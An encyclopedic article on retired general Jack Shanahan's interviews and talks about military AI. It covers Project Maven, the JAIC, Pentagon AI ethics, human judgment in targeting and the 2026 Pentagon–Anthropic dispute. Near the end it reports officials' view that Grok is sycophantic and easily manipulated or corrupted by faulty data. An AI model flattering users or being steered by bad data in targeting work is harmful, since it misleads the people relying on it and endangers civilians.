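# Jack Shanahan's interviews, podcasts and talks on military AI

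## Jack Shanahan and the record of his public statements

John N.T. "Jack" Shanahan is a retired US Air Force lieutenant general who set up and led two organizations to bring artificial intelligence into American military use. Project Maven began in 2017 as a program to use computer vision on drone video. The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), which he directed from January 2019 to June 2020, was meant to spread AI across the armed forces. Both belonged to the US Department of Defense, which the present administration calls the Department of War. Since retiring, he has continued to talk about military AI as a private citizen, mostly on podcasts and panels.

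Shanahan took up AI late in his career, in the office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Intelligence, which he joined in 2015. He was commissioned in 1984 through the officer training program at the University of Michigan and flew more than 2,800 hours as a navigator in F-4 and F-15E fighters and the RC-135 reconnaissance plane, according to a note accompanying his 2017 interview with OTH (Over the Horizon, an online military journal). He later commanded the 25th Air Force, an intelligence organization, and worked on the Pentagon's policy staff. He described this earlier background as "a dog's breakfast" in *AI and Defense Innovation, With Lt. Gen. Jack Shanahan*, a 2021 podcast from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank.

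Shanahan retired in 2020 after 36 years in the military. He is now an adjunct senior fellow at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS's biography, *John (Jack) N.T. Shanahan*, also lists a seat on a National Academies committee on testing AI for the Air Force and consulting work on AI for national security.

### What Project Maven and the JAIC were built to do

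Maven began because drones were sending back more footage than analysts could watch. The analysts sat at their screens for twelve hours at a time, and Shanahan told ITIF that ten hours of a twelve-hour flight might show nothing but clouds or empty ground. He gave the problem to a Marine colonel on his staff. The Pentagon had plenty of AI research but nothing it could field within a year, so they went to commercial firms, which offered computer vision, software that learns from labeled images to recognize objects. Deputy Secretary of Defense Robert Work backed the project, formally the Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team, and work started in April 2017.

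Shanahan explained the method to OTH that November. The team had to obtain the video, process it and get people to label what was in it, using software and training from a data-labeling company. He later recalled people driving pickup trucks from site to site to collect tapes. Four start-ups then each built an algorithm from the same data, a contest he called "the Darwinism approach". A large internet company, later identified as Google, worked on a more difficult sensor, Gorgon Stare, which films a wider scene than analysts can watch. The software drew a box on the screen around each object it detected and gave a confidence level. Geo-registration then matched the detections to places on the ground, which he said would "allow for targeting and other operational activities". The first users were to be special operations units in Africa. He expected the early algorithms to fall short and planned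 three rounds of work, which would add more kinds of object and more aircraft.

*Lt. Gen. (ret.) John (Jack) N.T. Shanahan*, a biography on the national security law site Just Security, describes Maven as the Pentagon's first operational AI program. Whether that is true depends on what counts as AI. Shanahan himself counts the older software in the Navy's Aegis combat system as AI, and Aegis was at sea decades before Maven.

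The Maven name now also covers Maven Smart System, a later and much larger platform made by the software company Palantir. It combines many intelligence sources to help find and process targets. In *AI, Drones, and the Iran War*, a June 2026 panel at the Council on Foreign Relations, Shanahan put the number of sources at 170 and said that the object detection and tracking of the early days were still central to the platform. More than 100,000 personnel use it, according to a Pentagon official cited in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026).

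Shanahan says the platform also includes Claude, a large language model (LLM) from Anthropic. LLMs, which also power ChatGPT, are AI models trained on large amounts of text. They can summarize reports and answer questions about them, whereas the original Maven software detected objects in video.

Neither version of Maven is an autonomous weapon, meaning one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A drone that flies without a pilot doesn't necessarily meet this definition. Most of the drones that Iran fired in the 2026 war flew to preprogrammed targets, which people had selected before launch. The Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, restricts autonomous weapons but does not ban them, as Shanahan stressed to the CFR audience.

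Maven dealt only with intelligence, and the JAIC was supposed to do the same work for the rest of the Pentagon. In June 2018 Deputy Secretary Patrick Shanahan (no relation) told the Pentagon's chief information officer, Dana Deasy, to establish it. Jack Shanahan described the plan to senators the following March, two months into the job. His testimony is in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Artificial Intelligence Initiatives Within the Department of Defense* (2021), the printed record of the hearing. He said the center would field AI quickly and leave basic research to others, chiefly the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. It would run large projects that spanned the services and share its tools and software libraries with smaller projects that the services ran themselves.

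The center's first two large projects were to predict maintenance needs on H-60 helicopters and to help with wildfires and hurricanes, both tasks far from combat. The center planned a cyber project for the next fiscal year, and its staff were still defining one for operations against "peer competitors". It had 30 people at the time. The Pentagon has since folded it into its Chief Digital and AI Office, according to the introduction to DefenseScoop's *Jack Shanahan*.

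### From official to commentator

Until the middle of 2020, Shanahan was defending programs he ran, sometimes in front of the people who funded them. His prepared statement for the Senate closely follows the National Defense Strategy, and he ended his spoken remarks by thanking the senators for their support and announcing that the JAIC was "open for business". When he and Deasy presented the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI in February 2020, he spoke for the whole institution. He said that the nation that put such principles into practice would lead in AI for years, and that the US military "intends to do just that", a line that the U.S. Army's *DOD adopts 5 principles of artificial intelligence ethics* quotes. Secrecy also limited what he could say. When he raised the subject of "counter-AI" with OTH, meaning ways to deceive or destroy an enemy's algorithms, he said only that the Pentagon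 was thinking about it.

He could still be blunt in uniform. In November 2019, at a conference of the congressionally chartered National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, he said that plenty of technology workers wanted to help the Pentagon but "we don't make it easy for them" (Breaking Defense, *Google To Pentagon*, 2019). However, he was criticizing how the Pentagon went about something he supported.

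After he retired, Shanahan could criticize the choices of the Pentagon's leaders. In *Written Testimony of Lieutenant General John (Jack) N.T. Shanahan (USAF, Ret.)* (2023), for a Senate forum on AI, he wrote that the Pentagon's AI funding did not match its leaders' rhetoric, and he called for a review of the mandate of the office that had absorbed the JAIC. By 2026 he was commenting on an ongoing war and on the government's dispute with Anthropic.

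Shanahan still had ties to government and the defense industry after he retired. When he recorded an episode of The Gradient, an AI podcast, he was a special government employee supporting the same AI commission and sat on an advisory group for the defense contractor CACI. These ties don't discredit what he says, but they are relevant when he argues for larger AI budgets.

Since 2020 Shanahan has been freer to speak, but he has also lost his inside view. His firsthand knowledge of Maven comes from its first two years, and he often reasons from experience when he discusses current systems. When asked at CFR whether Israel was using its Gaza targeting software against Iran, he said there was "no question in my mind", because Israel had built the system for war and would use it in any war. He is probably right, but this is an inference, and he worded it as one ("I fully expect").

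### How good the record is

The Senate hearing is the best evidence from his official years because the printed volume has both what he said aloud and the statement he submitted. The 2017 OTH interview is also a transcript, though the opening exchanges are missing because of a technical fault. The Pentagon published a transcript of his August 30, 2019 press briefing, which the Defense Innovation Board's *DIB AI Principles Primary Document* cites. The ITIF podcast and the CFR panel, both from his retirement, also have transcripts. The 2023 testimony is complete, but he wrote it in advance, so it doesn't show how he answered questions.

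Some of the transcripts are unreliable. Software produced the ITIF transcript, which reads "platforms and centers" where Shanahan must have said "sensors". More seriously, the CFR transcript attributes to another panelist, Steven Feldstein, a passage that may well be Shanahan's. It is about how little AI most drones contain and the absence so far of truly intelligent swarms. The third panelist, Amy McAuliffe, then credits Shanahan with having just raised swarms, but no earlier remark under his name mentions them. Quoting the passage as either man's requires checking the recording first.

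His recollections also need checking. In 2021 he said that Maven delivered its first algorithm to combat operations within six months. But in November 2017, seven months in by his own count, delivery was still up to three weeks away, though even that was fast by Pentagon standards.

For some events the sources are news reports or video. Breaking Defense quotes him at length from the November 2019 conference, but with cuts, and at one point the editors insert a comment in the middle of his sentence. FedScoop (2019) covered the launch of the Pentagon's AI strategy that February, which he and Deasy discussed with reporters. *2019 Kalaris Conference* (2019), from CSET, a Georgetown University research center, links to a recording of his September talk there. The Department of Defense's *DOD Officials Discuss Artificial Intelligence Ethics* (2020) is a 46-minute video of the ethics briefing. Its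 caption gives the date as February 21, but DVIDS (2020), the military's media service, gives February 24 and a start time, so the later date is more likely.

The record is weakest for Shanahan's recent podcasts. The written material about them is mostly a paragraph from the producers, which is good evidence of the topics but poor evidence of his wording. These podcasts are Frazier and Shanahan (2025), in *Scaling Laws*, from the legal site Lawfare; ChinaTalk's *WarTalk*; and two entries on the think tank CNAS's site, *AI on the Battlefield* (2026) and *AI, Trust, and the Future of Warfare* (2026). The same limits apply to his DefenseScoop interview, which CNAS's *Jack Shanahan* (2026) lists under March 9. The interview deals partly with Track 2 dialogue, which is talks outside formal diplomacy between unofficial experts from different countries.

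These are the main appearances:

| Date | Venue | Form | Subject | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 16, 2017 | OTH | Interview | Maven's first months | Transcript, opening lost |
| February 12, 2019 | Pentagon, with Dana Deasy | Media roundtable | Launch of the AI strategy | News reports |
| March 12, 2019 | Senate subcommittee | Testimony | Plans for the JAIC | Full transcript and statement |
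| August 30, 2019 | Pentagon | Press briefing | The Pentagon's AI projects | Official transcript |
| September 25, 2019 | Georgetown University | Talk with Jason Matheny | Founding of the JAIC | Video |
| November 2019 | AI commission's conference | Panel with Google's Kent Walker and Eric Schmidt | Google and Maven | News reports |
| February 24, 2020 | Pentagon, with Dana Deasy | Press briefing | Ethical principles for AI | Video |
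| September 2021 | ITIF | Podcast | His career, Maven and the JAIC | Automatic transcript |
| December 6, 2023 | Senate AI Insight Forum | Written statement | How to adopt AI faster | Full text |
| July 22, 2025 | Lawfare's Scaling Laws | Podcast | AI in defense; the "arms race" idea | Summary |
| March 2026 | DefenseScoop | Interview | Track 2 dialogue with China | Summary |
| May 2026 | ChinaTalk | Podcast panel | The Iran war; Anthropic | Summary |
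| June 2026 | National Security Law Today (American Bar Association) | Podcast | Maven and AI on the battlefield | Summary |
| June 2026 | CFR | Panel | AI and drones in the Iran war | Full transcript |
| July 2026 | Tipping Spears | Podcast | Leading new organizations; trust | Summary |

Several smaller appearances fill gaps in the record. *Joint Artificial Intelligence Center Director Tells Naval War College Audience* (Steele, 2019) covers a talk Shanahan gave to officers in December 2019. West Point's Combating Terrorism Center (CTC) published a written interview with him when the JAIC was just over a year old. *Technology, Innovation, and Modern War* (Blank, 2020) records a guest lecture he gave on military uses of AI a few months after he retired.

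The list of recent publications and news in Shanahan's CNAS biography labels every item "By Lt. Gen. Jack Shanahan", including his interview with DefenseScoop and press stories that quote him. One of those stories has a headline about an escalating AI arms race, but he disputed the arms race narrative on Frazier and Shanahan's podcast. A reader who thought he wrote that headline would conclude that he had changed his mind.

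Shanahan also posts on LinkedIn, and Just Security links to his account. LinkedIn posts are hard to cite because the site hides much of its content from people who have not logged in, and authors can edit or delete their posts at any time. News reports and reprints that quote the posts are better sources because they preserve the wording as of a known date. Full reprints are best, since a reporter who has room to quote only one line will tend to pick the sharpest one.

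## How fast to field AI, and what people must still decide

Shanahan made his starkest case for speed in November 2019, while he was running the JAIC. According to VentureBeat, he predicted at the AI commission's conference that future battles would be shockingly fast and bloody, "maybe in microseconds at times". He said people could not keep up, so the fight "has to be algorithm against algorithm". The United States would face "an unacceptably high risk of losing that conflict", he said, if the enemy had the machines and it did not.

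Shanahan wanted AI at every level of the military, because the people who know a problem firsthand can best see how to use AI to address it. He accepted that so many separate experiments would bring more risk, but he wanted rigorous testing before anything reached the field, so that AI would not "take on a life of its own, so to speak".

Some kinds of combat are that fast. Heather Roff, main author of the Defense Innovation Board's report on AI principles, gave VentureBeat the example of cybersecurity software that finds and patches bugs on its own, where "humans can't be in the loop". But a decision to bomb a building can usually wait at least a few minutes. Shanahan's argument is much stronger for cyber operations than for choosing targets on the ground, and most of the later controversy has been about targets.

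### Low-consequence uses first

In his Georgetown talk, about six weeks before the conference, Shanahan had described a gradual approach. The JAIC would start with its helicopter and disaster projects and take up intelligence analysis and targeting the next year. AI would reach command posts before weapons. Each project would start with a narrow use, such as a small quadcopter that helps troops clear a cave, and the center would prove that the system worked before anyone ordered it in large numbers. Experiments, simulations and wargames would show what a system could not do.

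Shanahan said, "We will use artificial intelligence in our weapons systems," according to Breaking Defense's *No AI For Nuclear Command & Control*, though he declined to "go straight to" lethal autonomous weapons. The only use he ruled out was nuclear command and control.

Shanahan explained most fully why the Pentagon should start with lower-consequence AI projects in his interview with the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point. He said the Pentagon had learned from such projects how to manage AI programs without "disrupting existing operations or risking lives". It would not use AI for a mission if it could not do so ethically. He conceded that authoritarian governments face fewer barriers to fielding technology, but he expected their advantage to be temporary.

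His argument is weakest in its list of lower-consequence uses, which puts intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance beside disaster relief and maintenance. He had told OTH in 2017 that Maven's detections would allow for targeting. The risk of an object detector depends on what people do with its output. Mistaking a truck for a missile launcher is harmless if an analyst is only counting vehicles, but deadly if the next step is a strike.

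The cautious phase was also short. By Shanahan's last day at the center, in May 2020, the JAIC had given the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton an $800 million task order for its warfighting projects, which included coordinating weapons to make them more lethal. His parting advice, quoted in FedScoop's *Military's AI hub is ready to think about war*, was "I would say we have to go faster." He still put testing first for anything in the chain from finding a target to striking it, because unusual data can confuse AI and an enemy can supply such data on purpose.

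### The five ethical principles

The ethical principles that Shanahan and Deasy presented in February 2020 cover combat and noncombat uses alike. The official wording, which the Pentagon's own article on the principles reproduces, comes to this:

- Responsible: personnel use "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and remain responsible for how they develop, deploy and use AI.
- Equitable: the Pentagon takes deliberate steps to reduce unintended bias.
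- Traceable: the relevant people understand the technology and how its makers developed it, and others can audit the methods, data and documentation.
- Reliable: each system has explicit, well-defined uses, and testers check that it is safe, secure and effective in those uses throughout its life.
- Governable: the system can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and there is a way to disengage it or switch it off if it misbehaves.

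The Defense Innovation Board drafted the principles, and the Pentagon changed some of the wording. The board's version of "governable" called for "human or automated disengagement or deactivation". The final version doesn't specify whether a human or an automated system does this. Air Force Times' *The Pentagon now has 5 principles for artificial intelligence* called such changes potentially contentious. Shanahan attributed most of them to lawyers and said that they kept "the spirit and intent" of the draft. He is mostly right about the change to "governable", because the board's wording already allowed an automatic shutoff instead of a human one. He also noted that the Pentagon had broadened "traceable", which in the draft applied only to technical experts.

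Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studies AI in warfare, had a more basic objection. She worried that the exercise was "ethics-washing" and said the word "appropriate" was "open to a lot of interpretations", according to the Associated Press' *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war* (2020). The first principle is indeed too vague for anyone to prove a violation. "Reliable" and "traceable" are better because an inspector can check whether a system has a defined use, test results and an audit trail.

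Shanahan told the CFR audience in June 2026 that he was still very proud of the principles. He liked about 80% of the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy, but he was troubled that it conflated responsible AI with diversity programs, which he said were unrelated, and that it favored going fast at all costs.

### Old software and data

Shanahan blames slow progress on data problems as well as caution. At Georgetown he said that finding, cleaning, labeling and integrating data made up 80% of the challenge (Georgetown Security Studies Review, *Real Minds Gather to Discuss Artificial Intelligence at the Kalaris Intelligence Conference*, 2019). He told the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point that the Pentagon would have to accept existing systems' data as it is, or "play the data as it lies". For new weapons, he said, it should plan for data as seriously as for cost and schedule.

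He developed the argument in *Software-Defined Warfare*, a 2022 report he wrote with Nand Mulchandani, the JAIC's first chief technology officer, who by then held the same job at the CIA. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, published the report, whose summary describes software as the military's most potent weapon. "Software-defined" is a computer industry term for moving control out of many separate devices and into shared software, so that engineers can manage the devices as one system and change its behavior with an update. Shanahan and Mulchandani's own article on the report, *Software-defined warfare* (2022), calls this a version of centralized direction and decentralized execution.

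The report's recommendations included large numbers of cheap, disposable devices with built-in autonomy, and an architecture with no single point of failure. At the launch, Shanahan said AI needed such changes because the JAIC's tools had been "bolt-on solutions to legacy platforms", which worked, but not nearly as well as AI designed into a weapon from the start. Defense One's *DOD Must Put Software at the Core of Its Operations, Report Says* (2022) covered the event.

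Shanahan repeated the point to the Senate forum in 2023, calling such add-ons a "sidecar" and urging the services to include AI requirements early in a weapon's development. He wasn't proposing to scrap the old hardware. He said Ukraine had shown that militaries didn't have to choose between AI and Javelin antitank missiles, and he could imagine AI in Javelins too.

This program makes human control harder because a device with built-in autonomy can keep working after it loses contact with its operator, when nobody can approve what it does next. Shanahan and Mulchandani wrote that they did not expect machines to displace people, and that people and machines should each do what they do best. By 2023 Shanahan was more specific, saying that AI should help people make better decisions but "where appropriate and feasible" should also act on conditions that humans have defined, which "potentially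 includes the employment of weapons".

In the same statement he recommended fielding minimum viable products, early versions that are good enough to use and that developers improve with users' feedback. He also called testing at least as important for AI as for any other military system, and saw "no inherent contradiction" between speed and assurance. That seems right for maintenance software, because a mechanic can report a bad prediction, but a targeting tool's first bad prediction may kill someone. His answer was to try new technology in experiments, wargames and exercises, which works only if commanders wait for the results.

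### Directive 3000.09 and two standards of human involvement

Pentagon policy does not require a person to approve every attack. At CFR, Shanahan explained that the strict part of Directive 3000.09 applies when a weapon selects its own targets. Senior officials must review the program for such a weapon before design and again before fielding.

The directive also requires designers to leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" when commanders and operators use force, according to a 2023 summary from the U.S. Department of Defense. Operators need training on what the weapon can and can't do in realistic conditions, and an interface they can readily understand, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*.

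Shanahan admitted "you can parse that all day long". Many campaigners and diplomats prefer a different standard, meaningful human control. He warned that people often confuse the two. A commander who sends an autonomous weapon into an area with only enemy warships has exercised judgment, even if nobody approves each attack. Supporters of meaningful human control generally want people to have more say over the attack itself, though they disagree about how much.

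Liz O'Sullivan had made this objection in 2019. She had quit the AI company Clarifai over its work on Maven and belonged to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. She told VentureBeat that people were reading "appropriate levels of human judgment" as a promise that humans would always control autonomous weapons, and she wanted the military to adopt meaningful human control instead. She was right about the misreading, because three months later the Associated Press reported that the directive "requires humans to be in control of automated weapons", though Shanahan says it does not.

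Underwater drones show why the choice of standard matters. A subcommittee of the IEEE, an engineering society, spent more than a year on a scenario involving one, and Shanahan was associated with that work. Communication with such a vehicle is poor, and its AI model will drift, becoming less predictable as it meets new data. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit is working on ways to send it updates. If the vehicle were armed and out of contact, nobody could approve or stop an attack. It could still pass the directive's reviews, but it would be hard to say that it was under meaningful human control.

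Hawks, on the other hand, argue that stopping to ask a human's permission could cripple American robots against less restrained Russian or Chinese ones, as Breaking Defense noted in its report on the Georgetown talk. The Pentagon had by then switched from speaking of a human "in the loop" to a human "on the loop", partly because cyber operations can't wait for a person. The directive already gives hawks much of what they want, since it allows autonomous weapons that pass review, but the reviews still cause delay.

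The Trump administration has sided with the hawks who oppose delay. On June 5, 2026, the president ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). A week later Arizona senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat and former Marine, protested in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Gallego (2026) warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He added that an enemy might manipulate a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an accident so that the host country would restrict or expel US forces.

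Shanahan responded that "speed without proper test and evaluation is a catastrophe waiting to happen", according to the aggregator Puresource News. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee has endorsed a bill that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported that the update to the directive was due by early September, so the rules may have changed since Shanahan described them.

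### From discovery to approval in the Iran war

The two senior reviews seem to have had little relevance to how AI helped choose targets in the Iran war, because AI recommended targets and people approved them. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign as head of Central Command, has said humans made the final decisions. Shanahan described the process at CFR.

The Maven Smart System draws on roughly 170 sources. It includes object detection and Claude but does much else, and Shanahan thought it "a fair question" how much of the rest is AI and how much is ordinary software that matches and combines records.

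The next step is target discovery, in which AI may help analysts find something worth striking. The staff must then nominate the target. A human, usually the three-star general or admiral in charge of the air, land or naval forces, decides whether to hit it. Very sensitive targets may go to a four-star commander, the secretary of defense or the White House.

How long this takes depends on the kind of target. Staff vet a list of deliberate targets in advance. Dynamic targets are ones that forces find during operations, such as a person who has just come out of a bunker. Shanahan said the whole process can take "single-digit minutes" for dynamic targets.

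Shanahan's main worry was that the people who approve targets might end up "rubber-stamping" them as commanders asked for more. In every war, he said, the military works through its prepared list in about two weeks, and commanders then demand new targets. If AI can supply them, the demand will grow. He was unimpressed by boasts of a thousand targets a day. "Maybe you only need to hit ten targets," he said, if those ten would bring down the regime.

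Shanahan used to say that AI would give targeting staff and analysts more time to review their work. He told the panel that he was "not sure now" because the pressure to do more had become so intense.

This is a different kind of speed from the one he predicted in 2019. Iran's drones, as far as he could tell, had no AI, so American commanders did not have to decide in seconds to keep up with an enemy algorithm. The United States set much of the pace itself. The war also gives little support to the complaint that human approval slows US forces, since Central Command kept human approval and still struck very quickly. A war with China, with jammed communications and AI on both sides, could be different.

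### How much time is enough

Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, another speaker at CFR, cited 13,000 strikes in 38 days. He said that a thousand strikes in a day would leave about seventy seconds for each decision, and asked whether seventy seconds or a couple of minutes would count as enough time for meaningful review.

The seventy-second figure is a rough calculation, and nobody timed an actual review. Dividing a day by a thousand targets gives 86 seconds each, assuming a single reviewer takes them one by one around the clock. The whole campaign averaged 342 strikes a day, which gives about four minutes each on the same assumption. Teams working in parallel would have had longer.

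Feldstein also said that AI had assisted all 13,000 strikes. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) gives 13,000 as the total number of strikes in the campaign. Its AI-assisted figure is roughly 1,000 targets, which Central Command generated and prioritized in the first 24 hours using Claude through the Maven Smart System. The paper also cites a book on Project Maven for a later pace of 5,000 targets in a single day, which would give a lone reviewer 17 seconds for each.

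More time would not necessarily have prevented the war's most notorious mistake, the February 28 strike on a school in Minab. Shanahan doubted that AI was the root cause, though he said he had few facts and was relying on instinct from 36 years in uniform. He guessed that an existing database listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, that a school had moved in, and that people missed the change. Commanders probably approved the strike quickly because the site was already on the standing list.

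If he is right, this was a deliberate target that the military could have checked long before the war, and the people who approved it still missed the error. Feldstein thought reviewers had been inclined to accept the information in front of them, whether a person or an AI had made the error. Shanahan suggested that AI could help by flagging other sources, such as a public map that shows a school at the site.

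Witnesses similarly told Congress on September 16, 2026, that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). One reason is automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much, especially under time pressure. Kane and Chaudhry think LLMs make this worse because they produce articulate recommendations with precise coordinates.

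Shanahan would have kept such models in experiments for longer before using them in combat. He said their makers had advised the Pentagon to test them independently, and he was not convinced that it had. His concern here was with uses such as ranking targets and planning operations; he considers LLMs unfit for autonomous weapons. After the war, he said, the military must compare how well humans did alone, machines alone and the two together. In the early days of Maven he sometimes felt that people were holding machines to a higher standard than humans, and he thinks only data can show what the standard should be. Feldstein cited reports of a 10% error rate for Israel's targeting systems in Gaza but knew of no public figure for Iran.

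The Pentagon's current policy makes careful testing harder. Its January 2026 strategy calls for adopting new frontier models within 30 days of release. Kane and Chaudhry agree that many of the old barriers should have been removed, but they say the Pentagon has not added the evaluators, infrastructure or lawyers needed to keep up with this pace. The 2020 principle of reliability also depends on a system having well-defined uses to test. A general-purpose model has many uses, and its developer may replace it within months.

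## The Pentagon's disputes with Google and Anthropic

Shanahan dealt with a company's refusal to supply AI to the military in 2018, when Google's employees protested against Maven. In 2026, he watched from outside as Anthropic refused to drop two limits on how the Pentagon could use Claude, and this time he mostly sided with the company.

### Google and Maven

Google joined Maven about six months after the project started, two months after the four start-ups did. "Nobody had ever expected Project Maven to have Google as a partner," Shanahan told ITIF. The company's engineers wrote software to detect objects in video from unarmed drones.

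Google's role became public in the spring of 2018, and thousands of employees signed an open letter to chief executive Sundar Pichai. They wrote that Google "should not be in the business of war" and asked him to cancel the project and promise never to build warfare technology. Managers had assured them that the software would not fly drones or launch weapons. The employees replied that the military could easily use it to help with those tasks once Google delivered it.

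They were right about where the technology was heading. An unarmed drone can still find targets for weapons, and Shanahan himself had expected Maven to help with targeting, as its successor now does.

Liz O'Sullivan, the former Clarifai employee, made a more moderate case. She told VentureBeat that the government needed technologists' help and that the whole industry shouldn't abandon it. But an object detector designed for civilians can also be used in a weapon, and secrecy can keep engineers from knowing what they are working on. She thought such work "has to be consensual", meaning that people had to understand what it was for.

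Google declined to renew its Maven contract and pledged not to use AI in weapons (O'Brien, 2026, *Former General sees Pentagon painting ‘bullseye’ on Anthropic*). Shanahan told ITIF that the partnership had lasted about a year and a half. He called the Google engineers on the project world class and said they "were not the ones protesting", which may be true, though people who object to a project are unlikely to volunteer for it.

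In November 2019 he discussed the episode at the AI commission's conference with Kent Walker, Google's head of global affairs, and Eric Schmidt, its former chief executive. Shanahan was conciliatory, acknowledging that mistrust had flared up and saying that the backlash had revealed wider worries among technology workers about helping the military. He concluded that the Pentagon had to communicate its objectives clearly. Walker said it had been "frustrating" to hear doubts about Google's commitment to national security, and he pointed to its work with the JAIC on cybersecurity and health care. The panel was friendly and included none of the protesters. Maven had followed a recommendation by Schmidt and the Defense Innovation Board, which he chaired.

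Clearer communication would have helped people like O'Sullivan, who wanted to know what they were building, but it would have done little for employees who opposed all warfare technology. A frank account of how Maven could help with targeting might even have led more people to sign the letter.

### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks, and its contracts with the Pentagon had never covered two uses of those models. In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow its models to be used for "all lawful purposes". The chief Pentagon spokesman, Sean Parnell, gave the company until 5:01 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, the Pentagon would end the partnership and declare Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label normally meant for foreign adversaries. Officials also threatened to invoke the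 Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that might let the military use Anthropic's Claude models without the company's consent.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused the day before the deadline. The blog post *Anthropic and the DoW* reproduces his statement, which explains the two limits:

- **Fully autonomous weapons.** Amodei meant weapons that select and engage targets with no human in the loop. He supported partially autonomous weapons and thought that fully autonomous ones might prove critical one day, but he said that today's leading models were not reliable enough to power them. Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on making them more reliable, and the Pentagon had not accepted.
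- **Mass surveillance of Americans.** Amodei accepted the use of AI for foreign intelligence. At home, he said, the government can lawfully buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a full picture of anyone's life.

Parnell said the Pentagon wanted to do neither of these things, and that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal. But Amodei's example was a practice that is legal now, so a promise to obey the law would not rule it out. While Hegseth was announcing the supply chain designation, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, was on the phone still asking Anthropic to allow analysis of some bulk data on Americans. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon assault on Anthropic sends shockwaves across Silicon Valley* (2026) attributes this account to a person familiar with the talks.

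### Shanahan's LinkedIn post

Shanahan posted his view on LinkedIn on February 26, the day of Amodei's statement. The AI critic Gary Marcus reprinted the post with Shanahan's permission in *Retired US Air Force General Jack Shanahan on the Anthropic-Pentagon tensions*, and it became Shanahan's most quoted recent statement. In it, Shanahan admitted that people might expect him to take the Pentagon's side after its dispute with Google.

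His argument starts with reliability. He wrote that no LLM, "anywhere, in its current form", belonged in a fully autonomous lethal weapon, and that it was "ludicrous even to suggest it". He added that Directive 3000.09 would not allow such a use without sufficient human oversight, "at least in theory". In his view, Anthropic's limit was reasonable because it ruled out something the Pentagon should not do and the Pentagon's own policy already restricted. He thought the surveillance limit was reasonable too, but gave no argument for it beyond "No thanks."

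Shanahan wrote that Claude was already in use across the government and that removing it would damage the Maven Smart System. He called the threatened supply chain designation "laughable" and self-defeating, and found it "bizarre" to use the Defense Production Act against a company's will. He wrote that everyone would lose. He thought the two sides should have settled their differences quietly, and he wanted government, industry and academia to work out rules for all frontier models.

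The point about the directive is the weakest part, because the directive does not ban autonomous weapons and the Pentagon can rewrite it. A limit in a contract is worth having because the Pentagon can't change it alone, which is also why officials could object to the limit even if they had no plans to cross it.

Shanahan's warning that frontier models are "not ready for prime time in national security settings" is also in some tension with his complaint that removing one would do serious damage. Both can be true if Claude is useful for work that people check and dangerous when they rely on it too much, but then "not ready for prime time" is too sweeping.

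CNAS's *The Pentagon and Anthropic* (2026) lists Shanahan's February 27 appearance on NBC's *Meet the Press Now*, where he reacted to President Trump's order that federal agencies stop using Anthropic's technology. The listing doesn't quote him. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that, in comments to the press at the time, he called Claude the "single most widely deployed AI system in the U.S. military" and said it made no sense to pull it out just as service members were becoming skilled with it.

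### Whether his view of LLMs still holds

Shanahan wrote about LLMs as they were in February 2026. Models have improved a great deal since, but he does not seem to have changed his mind. At CFR in June he still thought LLMs were unfit for autonomous weapons, and CNAS's summary of his July podcast mentions trust but no new view of the models.

A weapon that chooses its own targets has to recognize what it is looking at, often from a bad angle or through smoke, and an enemy will try to fool it. However much models improve, only tests in these conditions can show whether one is good enough. Shanahan doubted that the Pentagon had independently tested LLMs even for planning and ranking targets.

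Shanahan had written about every company's models, and officials at the General Services Administration, a federal procurement agency, were worried about Grok, a rival to Claude made by Elon Musk's company xAI. They thought it sycophantic and too easy to manipulate or corrupt with faulty data, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in *Anthropic and the DoW*. The Pentagon nevertheless agreed in February to use Grok in classified settings. The officials' opinions of a chatbot are weak evidence of how often it fails, but a model that bad data can mislead would be a poor choice for a weapon.

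### Why he had more sympathy for Anthropic

Shanahan wrote that he was sympathetic to Anthropic's position, "more so than I was to Google's in 2018." His only explanation was that the context was "very different" and that Anthropic was committed to helping the government.

Google left Maven entirely after its employees put pressure on managers who had agreed to do the work. Anthropic wanted to keep its contract. It had let the military use Claude for intelligence analysis, planning and cyber operations, and it promised to help with a smooth transition if the Pentagon replaced it. Anthropic's chief executive set the limits himself, and his staff cheered the decision.

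The military also had more to lose in 2026. Google was one of several companies building Maven's early software, while Claude was part of a system in daily use. *Anthropic and the DoW* includes one estimate that replacing Claude would take at least three months and perhaps more than a year.

The most important difference between the disputes is what the companies refused to do. Google's employees opposed object detection for intelligence, which Shanahan had built and was proud of. Anthropic objected to a use that he also considered reckless. His sympathy depended on agreeing with the limit, and he did not say whether a company should be able to impose a limit he thought foolish, which was the Pentagon's main question.

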